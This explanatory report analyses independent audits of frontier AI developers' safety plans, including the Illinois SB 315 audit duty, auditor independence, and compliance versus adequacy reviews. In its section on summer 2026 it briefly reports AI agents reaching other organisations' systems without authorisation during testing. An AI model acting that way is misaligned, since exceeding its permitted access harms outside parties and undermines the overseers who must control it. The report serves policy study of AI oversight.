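# Independent Audits of AI Developers' Safety Plans: Who May Audit and How Independence Is Enforced

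## What a developer's safety plan is and what it means to audit one

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of them publish a safety plan, which describes how the company will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. These risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over an AI system. Companies tend to call the plan a safety framework, and statutes call it a frontier AI framework. The developer writes the plan, carries it out and, by default, also judges whether it has done so. In an independent audit, someone else makes that judgment.

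The plans began as voluntary documents. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and by May 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Legislators then built on them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a plan and follow it, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, says the European Union's AI Act also builds on the companies' plans. A developer can therefore have more than one document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in a footnote that the company addresses the requirements of laws such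 as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so auditors have to know from the start which document they are auditing.

### One commitment from a plan

The rules in a safety plan are usually conditional commitments: if a model reaches capability X, then safeguard Y must be in place. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two such rules. OpenAI would not deploy a model with "High" capability until it had sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and for a model with "Critical" capability it also required safeguards during development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026, so those rules may have changed.

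Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, provides a fuller example. Capability X is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. For systems with that ability, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" a package it calls ASL-3 protections. The package includes classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and which must be at least as robust as Anthropic's first generation of classifiers. It also includes controls over which trusted users are exempt from the classifiers, continual testing for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), and security controls.

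In the next column of the same table, Anthropic says that any frontier developer at this threshold should have a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the product or stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously but declines to guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

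According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy listed the safeguards the company considered necessary to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated what the company will do from what would be enough to keep that risk acceptable.

### Audits and their neighbours

An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion others can rely on. In a financial audit, for example, the auditor checks a company's books against accounting rules, and investors who will never see the books read the auditor's opinion. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with "deep,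 secure access to non-public information".

The word "audit" is also used loosely for several other activities, a habit that Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, blames for mismatched expectations. The closest of these is model evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can guide a novice through making a toxin. The result helps establish whether the model has capability X, but not whether the company turned the classifiers on, who is exempt from them, or whether a manager waived a test to meet a launch date. Brundage and colleagues argue that no amount of testing models in isolation can fill this gap, because risk arises from the interaction of software, computing hardware and a company's governance, and because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. Auditors therefore treat evaluation results as only one kind of evidence.

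Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that between April and September 2026 the company offered outsiders rewards for jailbreaks against its biological-weapons classifiers, and compared their results with those of an automated attack system it had built. Such an exercise produces a list of weaknesses to fix, but it does not require anyone to judge whether the company kept to its safety plan.

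A company either has a certification or lacks it. Homewood and colleagues mention, for example, that Anthropic is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. A certifier normally audits a company before certifying it, but outsiders see only that the company passed, and a pass in security management is no evidence that a classifier would stop a would-be poisoner. An internal audit uses the same methods as an independent one, but the auditors work for the company they examine.

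Auditors have standard terms for this last difference. A first-party review is one that a developer carries out on itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an example, in which a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. In a second-party audit, a customer examines the developer, as when a bank sends its own security staff before buying the product. A third-party auditor is neither the developer nor one of its customers or affiliates. Government inspectors would fit that description, but the debate about third-party audits mostly concerns private and non-profit bodies.

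METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is one of these. From mid-August to late October 2026, it interviewed Anthropic's employees and analysed internal data that the company supplied. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though the developers it works with have given it access to models and free use of them.

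A third party can still work under the developer's constraints. Bogen grades assessments by how much the developer controls which systems are assessed, what questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings are made public. For example, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

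### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what its safety plan or the law requires, while an adequacy audit checks whether the plan, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low. Homewood and colleagues draw the same distinction, but they use the term compliance "review" when a company voluntarily submits to a check against its own rules. They associate "audit" with legal duties and with more formal work that gives a higher level of assurance.

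Anthropic has made a pledge about each kind of audit. About once a year, it will commission a third party to assess whether it kept its main procedural commitments, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It also says it will work towards regular outside review of its Risk Reports, the assessments of its models' dangers that it publishes every three to six months. The reviewers are to comment on the quality of its reasoning and the overall level of risk. Anthropic calls this review an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for it.

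The commitment on chemical and biological weapons shows how the two questions differ. A compliance auditor would start with the commitment's condition, checking whether Anthropic tested its models for the capability and sorted them correctly. The auditor would then check whether classifiers run on every product through which the public reaches the models concerned, whether those classifiers are at least as robust as the first generation, and whether every exempt user has gone through the access controls. The auditor could settle all of this from logs, test records and interviews, and could well find that Anthropic complied on every point.

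An adequacy auditor could reach the opposite result from the same facts. Suppose attackers have invented a kind of jailbreak that was unknown when Anthropic built its first classifiers, and it defeats both the old classifiers and the new ones. Anthropic has still kept its promise, which is tied to how good the first classifiers were. But a small, patient team can now get the help that the classifiers were meant to block, and Anthropic can no longer make the strong argument that the neighbouring column calls for. The auditor could also reach this result if the classifiers hold but the list of trusted users has grown to include thousands of people whose passwords are easy to steal.

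A developer can also break its plan without adding much risk. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had made the tests better, and it judged that this and several other lapses posed minimal risk. An outsider would probably agree about the three-day delay. Other lapses that Anthropic (2026) lists seem more serious. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. These lapses bear on whether Anthropic would have noticed a dangerous capability in time, and the judgment that they posed minimal risk came from Anthropic itself.

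Anthropic then clarified the deadline and lengthened the interval from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. Under the new text, a delay of three days past three months would not be a breach. Whatever the merits of that change, a developer can improve its compliance record by promising less, and an auditor who checks only compliance has no grounds to object.

Auditors who judge whether a plan is adequate can object to it, but they lack ready-made criteria. A compliance auditor can take a list of things to check from the plan, but for an adequacy audit somebody has to decide what risk is acceptably low and how strong the argument that a developer has achieved it must be. Anthropic concedes that parties may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and suggests that third parties should eventually determine which arguments are adequate.

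Whether the condition in a conditional commitment has been met can be a matter of judgement. METR's review of November 2026 dealt with another danger in Anthropic's policy, AI systems that speed up AI research itself. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models. The day before the filing, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are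 compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. An auditor checking whether a safeguard is now required must therefore examine a forecast as well as a test result.

### The information gap

All such checks depend on facts that few people know. Homewood and colleagues describe an information asymmetry between the people who implement a safety plan and nearly everyone else. Those who know less include customers, rival developers, governments and the public, as well as senior managers, the board and employees with limited visibility inside the company.

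Developers do not dispute this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for implementing its policy. He wrote that outsiders and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of how fast AI is progressing because most research happens inside the companies. He also accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

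That may well be right, and it is why publication alone is not enough. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and that interpreting them takes an expert. For example, the public has a redacted version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, while METR worked from a private version.

A board of directors has authority over the company but depends on the people it supervises for its facts. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then pass the report and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already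 pose much of the danger.

Anthropic also gives at least 200 employees the unredacted report, lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, and updates its board quarterly on those reports. Each of these measures works only if someone inside the company notices a problem and speaks up. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told outside reviewers about compliance problems they had not shared with upper management, but they also list self-censorship as one difficulty of such reviews.

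### What a legislator has to settle

Support for audits now extends to some of the companies that auditors would examine. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei (2026) wrote as Anthropic's chief executive, names testing and auditing among five principles for legislation on frontier AI. But most of the details of how audits would work remain unsettled. The auditor could be an accounting firm, a research non-profit or a member of a profession that does not exist yet. Legislators would also have to decide who chooses and pays the auditor, since the developer is the obvious candidate for both. They would have to decide whether reading the company's documents is enough or the auditor must also test the models and question the staff. Other open questions are who sees the results, how much is redacted, and who checks the auditor.

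## The argument for requiring outside review by someone other than the government

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also known as SB 315. Large AI developers must now hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, a duty that California and New York had not imposed, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The case for such a law has six premises:

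1. A published safety plan protects nobody unless the developer follows it.
2. Publication cannot show that the developer follows it, because the evidence is confidential and takes experts to read.
3. The developer's own staff are not credible judges of the matter.
4. Governments lack the staff, pay and speed to do all the checking themselves.
5. Private reviewers can become competent and independent enough to do it.
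6. Voluntary review will not reach the developers that need it most.

Premises 1 to 3 show only that someone outside the company should check, and a government inspector would do as well as a private auditor. The preference for private reviewers depends on premises 4 and 5, and the case for making review mandatory depends on premise 6. Premise 5 matters most, because a mandate without competent and independent reviewers produces only paperwork, but it also has the least evidence.

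### Premise 1: a plan has to be followed

The claim that checking makes a difference is close to a truism, but some evidence supports it. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees who expected an audit performed better and felt more accountable to their colleagues and managers.

Following a plan may not protect anyone either. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) criticizes commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company can keep without ever consulting an outsider. Homewood and colleagues accept that reviewing such commitments could turn into box-ticking. They suggest that reviewers list every commitment too vague to test, and that companies replace optional wording with conditions that trigger a specific action. Auditing even a weak plan can then do some good, if somebody acts on the list.

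### Premise 2: publication is not enough

Developers could publish much more before any outside audit. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they disclose, and they averaged 31% for disclosing how they mitigate risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models once in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites these scores. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. The report argues that the industry could disclose much more with little harm to security or trade secrets, since companies already produce most of the information for their own use.

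Bommasani and colleagues still conclude that disclosure will often fall short. Developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not fully understand the risks of a technology that is spreading so quickly. They also may not share everything they know. Energy companies, for example, did not fully share their insights into climate change with policymakers or the public, and Bommasani and colleagues think outside risk assessment could have given decision-makers the evidence they lacked. Under their "trust but verify" approach, policymakers should draw on what developers know about their own technology and make sure that others can validate what developers claim.

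Some of the confidential evidence could also help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues point out that, for this reason, developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. An outsider who reads those details in confidence can report a conclusion without revealing the method.

But that outsider could be an official. Bommasani and colleagues mention both government agencies and certified third-party auditors as possible readers, and they take no position on any bill. They also credit third-party evaluation with scale, diversity and independence, but they have in mind thousands of people willing to probe models for faults. One firm that a developer hires to read its records lacks that scale and has the sort of commercial tie they want evaluators to avoid. The California report therefore supports outside scrutiny in general better than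 it supports hired auditors in particular.

### Premise 3: developers judging themselves

Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer's expertise does not remove its conflict of interest. Its staff know its systems better than any outsider, and they sometimes report their own failures, as Anthropic did with its late evaluations. But a developer is competing on capability and speed while it decides whether its own model is too risky to release, and its safety team can come under pressure to test less or to approve a release early. Members of a close team may also keep their doubts to themselves even when no one pressures them to. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where too much self-certification let commercial pressure override safety concerns.

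Even a sound internal review may not convince anyone outside the company. Homewood and colleagues note that some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. A developer may therefore take less care over safety because it wrongly believes a rival has done so. An outside reviewer could relieve that pressure by finding that the rival followed its safety plan. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, accepts part of this reasoning, saying that third parties can use different methods to show whether a developer's conclusions about safety hold up.

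Premise 3 is well supported, then, and it does not require anyone to think that the staff are dishonest.

### Premise 4: what government examiners could do

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already test models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that these bodies have found safety problems that developers then fixed. This is evaluation rather than auditing, but a government that can evaluate models might also learn to audit developers.

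Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argues for government examiners on national security grounds. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he says outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Clearances matter because some of the knowledge needed to judge a weapons risk is secret. In November 2026 he and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, introduced a bill under which developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations.

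Others would create new institutions or expand existing ones. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Mark Warner for testing led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and one by Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed for an independent AI safety agency. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* quotes Joseph Miller, founder of the campaign group PauseAI UK, as telling reporters that "we need government to lead on it" because developers probably will not take strong enough measures otherwise. Miller was talking about who has to force the companies to act, so a law that requires them to hire private auditors might meet his demand.

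Brundage and colleagues argue against relying mainly on government, saying that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, adapt to new kinds of model, and match the pace of private companies. Gottheimer's own bill allows for some of these problems by letting a developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline. Brundage and colleagues also argue that leaving most of the auditing to private bodies keeps any one institution from controlling all the oversight, because governments will regulate AI, enforce the rules, and have their own national security interests in it.

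A legislature could remove some of these limits by spending more, but the worry about power would remain. Premise 4 establishes only that governments cannot easily do *all* the checking. They might still run the most sensitive tests, such as those that draw on classified knowledge of weapons, and leave private auditors to review company records and interview staff. The European think tank interface recommends building both kinds of capacity at once, by using public money to support a private assessment market and by creating or expanding government evaluation bodies.

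A government that requires outside audits must still oversee the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want public authorities to set minimum standards for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent work. A government that cannot hire enough experts to examine the developers will still need experts of the same kind to examine the auditors, though fewer of them.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private bodies a larger role than that of an auditor, who only checks a company against rules that someone else has written. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to bring them about. Every company covered by the law would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would write the detailed rules, work out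 how to check compliance, and compete for customers by finding better or cheaper methods.

Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring results and withdrawing regulators' licences. That could work for delivery drones, where officials can count the crashes. But catastrophes caused by frontier models would be rare, so a lax regulator and a strict one could have equally clean records for years. Officials would then have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes the expertise that governments are short of.

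### Premise 5: auditors who may not exist

The fight over the Illinois bill was mainly about whether qualified auditors and audit standards existed. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a legislative committee the bill would make private actors reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) said companies would face penalties of up to $3 million under a requirement they could not meet, because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. One opponent said at a hearing that the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist", according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as "one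 of the most important issues"* (2026). Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes State Senator Curran as saying he saw nothing in an early version to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

Legislators addressed some of these concerns by amending the bill to clarify who may audit and what an audit should include, and by delaying the audit requirement by a year, to 2028. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state House, said that both small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work. On the concern about private actors making public judgments, an auditor's opinion does not by itself penalize anyone, because only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the Act.

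The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights adds that the Act requires a fairly modest audit, which checks a developer against its own plan, and that the law itself will cause auditors and standards to emerge. The first point is strong, because compliance auditors can borrow methods from other industries. TechNet's complaint about subjective judgments is a stronger objection to audits of whether a plan is adequate. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, sees benefits in outside assessment, but its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. The paper also finds little agreement on what the main risks are.

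The prediction that demand will create a profession is less certain. Demand may well create firms that sell audits, but those firms could be good mainly at producing reports. Brundage and colleagues, who want these audits, say that one of the most urgent problems is increasing the supply of auditors quickly without losing quality. They also say that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most evaluators then had the same access to models as ordinary users, and few assessments looked at how a company was run.

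AI auditors may find independence harder to acquire than skill. Brundage and colleagues blame financial audit failures such as Enron and Wirecard on auditors that earned most of their revenue from a few large clients, and the frontier AI industry has only a few large potential clients.

For compliance audits, then, competence is a reasonable expectation. For adequacy audits it is unproven, and independence is unproven for both.

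### Premise 6: reaching the unwilling

Some developers have agreed to outside review without a law requiring it. Homewood and colleagues name Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as having committed to third-party compliance reviews by 2025. More developers might follow if it were profitable. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help a developer win government contracts and get insurance. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, as evidence that companies will pay for certification when customers avoid untested goods.

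But these rewards appeal most to a developer that expects to pass. A careless developer can make similar safety claims without paying for an audit, so a voluntary system puts the more careful company at a disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues add that a serious accident at one company can damage confidence in the whole industry.

The threshold a legislature sets determines whether an audit mandate reaches the right developers. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon, who leads the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The Illinois Act exempts nearly all of those companies because it covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue and very large computing use. But it would also exempt a company that had trained a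 dangerous model and still had little revenue. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would partly fix this by also covering developers of very large models that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

So there is good reason to think voluntary review leaves gaps, but nobody has shown that the developers above these thresholds are the ones that most need an audit.

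### What outside review costs

Fees are the most visible cost, and they rise with the length of the audit. Homewood and colleagues also count the hours managers spend negotiating terms, staff spend in interviews, and lawyers spend supervising what information is shared outside the company. Some of the money and time required is the same however narrow the review is, which is a greater burden for a small developer. A company can save time by appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and by reviewing itself first. An auditor's fee is unlikely to trouble a company with revenue above $500 million, but the company may find it much harder to spare the time of its few experts on a particular safeguard.

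Leaks could do more damage. A reviewer may learn where a company's security is weak, how it trains its models or when it plans to release one, and a thief could steal that information from the reviewer if it is stored badly. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure does not show how often auditors were at fault, but it does show that giving outsiders access carries a risk. Banks and defence contractors manage this risk by making reviewers read documents in a supervised room, logging every file they open, and limiting each person to the material the task requires. Reviewers can also reduce the risk by finding weaknesses before attackers do.

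Employees may withhold information from an auditor because they fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or worry that talking to an outsider breaches a confidentiality agreement. Money can also discourage openness. Homewood and colleagues describe research in which people were more willing to be dishonest as a group when they shared the reward, and they suggest that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. Legal risk is another reason to withhold information, since a report showing that a company knew of a danger and did nothing could help to prove negligence in court. Anonymous surveys, private interviews and whistleblower protection can help, but an auditor can rarely tell how much people have left unsaid.

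This makes false reassurance the most serious harm. If a developer ignores its plan and the auditor fails to notice, customers, insurers and officials may trust the company more than they would have without an audit. Brundage and colleagues hope that audits will encourage wider use of AI in high-stakes settings, and a mistaken audit would encourage it too. They also warn of an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud and the auditors claim much less. The opposite mistake, a finding against a developer that did comply, can unfairly harm its reputation, but the developer has every reason to contest it.

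Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote also warns that companies may capture their assessors, and that audit rules may become "regulatory moats" that protect large developers from new competitors.

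### How the summer of 2026 changed positions

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had reached other organisations' real systems without authorisation. This happened during the companies' own testing, where customers and outside researchers could not have seen the safeguards fail. The incidents therefore strengthened the case against relying on published plans and self-assessment, but they gave no evidence that private auditors would have caught the problem.

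The two companies had favoured mandatory audits before the disclosures. Both testified for the Illinois bill in May, when it passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says a similar audit clause had passed the New York legislature and then disappeared during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

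OpenAI changed its position on federal law in September. On the 9th, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, publicly called on Congress to enact mandatory national safety requirements. He also told lawmakers that the company supported the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill under which an outside organisation would judge whether a developer's safety measures are rigorous enough. CBS News reports that OpenAI had never before backed a federal audit mandate and has not endorsed the whole bill. The timing suggests that the incidents played a part, but Lehane's published reasons were more general. He wrote that the risks of advanced AI would not stay within a few laboratories.

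Anthropic moved from a framework to a draft bill, which it had shared with members of Congress by early November. Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and have to report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation. OpenAI, too, had supported the Illinois bill as a step towards a national standard. A single federal rule would spare large developers from facing a different audit in every state, so their support for a mandate does not show that they would support the strictest one.

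Campaigners tend to see audits as a minimum. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, called transparency, testing and auditing "foundational safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability". In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, proposing to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Gottheimer announced his bill for NSA reviews the same month.

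By the end of November, the disagreement extended to the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the Act's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

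## What laws and company pledges ask of an auditor

Illinois already had an audit duty in law while members of Congress were still debating the FRONTIER Act. The duty is one subsection of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from relying on developers' own accounts of themselves to independent verification. The extent of that move depends on a few phrases, several of which the legislature did not define.

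### Which developers the Illinois Act covers, and from when

Under the Act, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by building a powerful model in stages. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer, but only a large frontier developer needs an auditor. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a large group from avoiding the duty by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary.

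The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. If a company's revenue first passes $500 million during 2028, for example, it qualifies on 1 January 2029 and has until about the start of April to hire an auditor.

The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to write, publish and follow a safety plan begins only in January 2028, as does the audit requirement. An auditor who started work that month would find almost no record of compliance with the Illinois duty, and no report covering a full year under it can appear before 2029. Developers must retain an auditor "annually", but the Act doesn't set a deadline for the first report or specify the period it must cover.

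### What the Illinois auditor examines

The auditor reports only on whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act. Levi and colleagues describe the audit slightly more broadly, as a check on whether the developer has met the Act's obligations. Section 10 requires the developer to publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The auditor need not check compliance with the rules on reporting safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers, which are in other sections. The omission of incident reports is odd, because the Act lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead only if that law requires audits that cover incident reporting.

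This is a compliance audit. The plan must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators, but the developer chooses the approach. A company that set a very high threshold for weapons danger would still pass if it tested its models honestly against that threshold. The plan must also describe how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The auditor must confirm that the company held this review but need not agree with the result.

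Checking compliance with the ban on false statements brings the auditor closer to judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Suppose a developer publicly claims that its safeguards make its model very unlikely to help with biological weapons, but its own tests show that one in three attempts to bypass them succeeds. To decide whether the claim was materially false, the auditor has to read the tests and form some view of the danger. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor would judge whether the company had good grounds for its claim, which is easier than judging whether the claim was right.

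The auditor must also give a detailed assessment of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its own rules are followed. The assessment covers whether the developer has named senior people to carry out the requirements and given them real authority. Even if a developer complied for a year because it had no incentive to do otherwise, an auditor could find that the responsible executive had no power to delay a release and report that weakness before it led to a breach.

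### Who may do the audit in Illinois

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has used such specialists on earlier work could meet this test. A new firm might struggle to meet it, even if its founders are leading experts, because they may have no record of employing others. The clause does address Senator Curran's worry about his next-door neighbour.

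No official has to approve the developer's choice of auditor. The Illinois General Assembly created no licence or register for auditors, so the developer judges their competence when it hires them. The attorney general could challenge that judgement only afterwards, by suing the developer for failing to have the audit that the Act requires.

The Act bars a developer from retaining an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. This covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer and a developer that has invested in the auditor. It cannot cover the audit fee, which would ordinarily count as a financial interest, because the Act's next sentence allows the developer to pay the auditor. The Act does not define "financial interest" or set a minimum amount, so it is unclear whether a firm would be eligible if its pension fund held a few shares in a developer's parent company.

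The ban also seems to apply only to the auditing organisation, not to the people who work for it. The audit report must list everyone involved, any conflicts of interest they have, and the auditor's procedures for managing those conflicts. On this reading, a lead auditor with a large personal holding in the developer could lawfully sign the report as long as it disclosed the holding. The Act also sets no limit on how recently an auditor may have worked for the developer, and does not address whether the auditor may sell the developer consulting or testing at the same time.

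The ban on contingent fees means the developer may not make any payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it probably doesn't stop the developer from hiring a different auditor next year because this year's report was harsh, since the developer would have paid the first auditor in full.

### What the Illinois auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. For security, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and it may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of files.

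These rules protect real secrets, but they can also weaken the evidence behind an audit. Auditors normally keep working papers so that a colleague or an inspector can check how they reached a conclusion, and an auditor who cannot take notes has much less to show. The Act does not say what happens when a security rule prevents the auditor from doing the job properly. But the report must describe the auditor's method and the kind of information reviewed, so readers could at least learn of the restriction if the developer did not redact it.

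The access clause refers to "materials", which clearly includes test records, logs and minutes. It is less clear whether the auditor also has a right to interview employees or run tests on a model. An auditor who must assess whether senior staff have real authority could argue that this requires speaking to them, but the Act does not explicitly guarantee interviews.

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". If there were material deviations, it must explain them, give the reasons for them and recommend improvements. The auditor therefore has some freedom to treat a three-day delay as immaterial. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and can face civil penalties for failing to have the audit done.

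### What "generally accepted auditing standards" can mean

The auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". No such standards exist yet for frontier AI, which was one of NetChoice's main objections to the bill. The Act doesn't define the phrase or assign any agency to write the standards.

In American accounting, the phrase is a technical term for the rules that professional bodies and regulators set for auditing a company's financial statements. The rules require auditors to be trained and independent, plan their work, understand the company's internal controls, gather enough evidence and document what they did. A court could read the Act as adopting those rules, but much of their detail concerns accounts. A reading that favoured accountants would also fit badly with the competence clause, which requires experience with AI safety experts and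 does not mention an accountancy licence.

A looser reading seems more sensible, in which the auditor follows principles that auditors in many fields already share and adapts them to AI. The auditor could draw on accountants' attestation standards, which cover opinions on matters other than financial statements, such as data security, and on ISO 19011, an international guide to auditing management systems. The attestation standards require criteria that are objective, measurable, complete and relevant. If a safety plan consists of phrases like "we may consult experts", an auditor working to those standards would have to report that there was little to audit.

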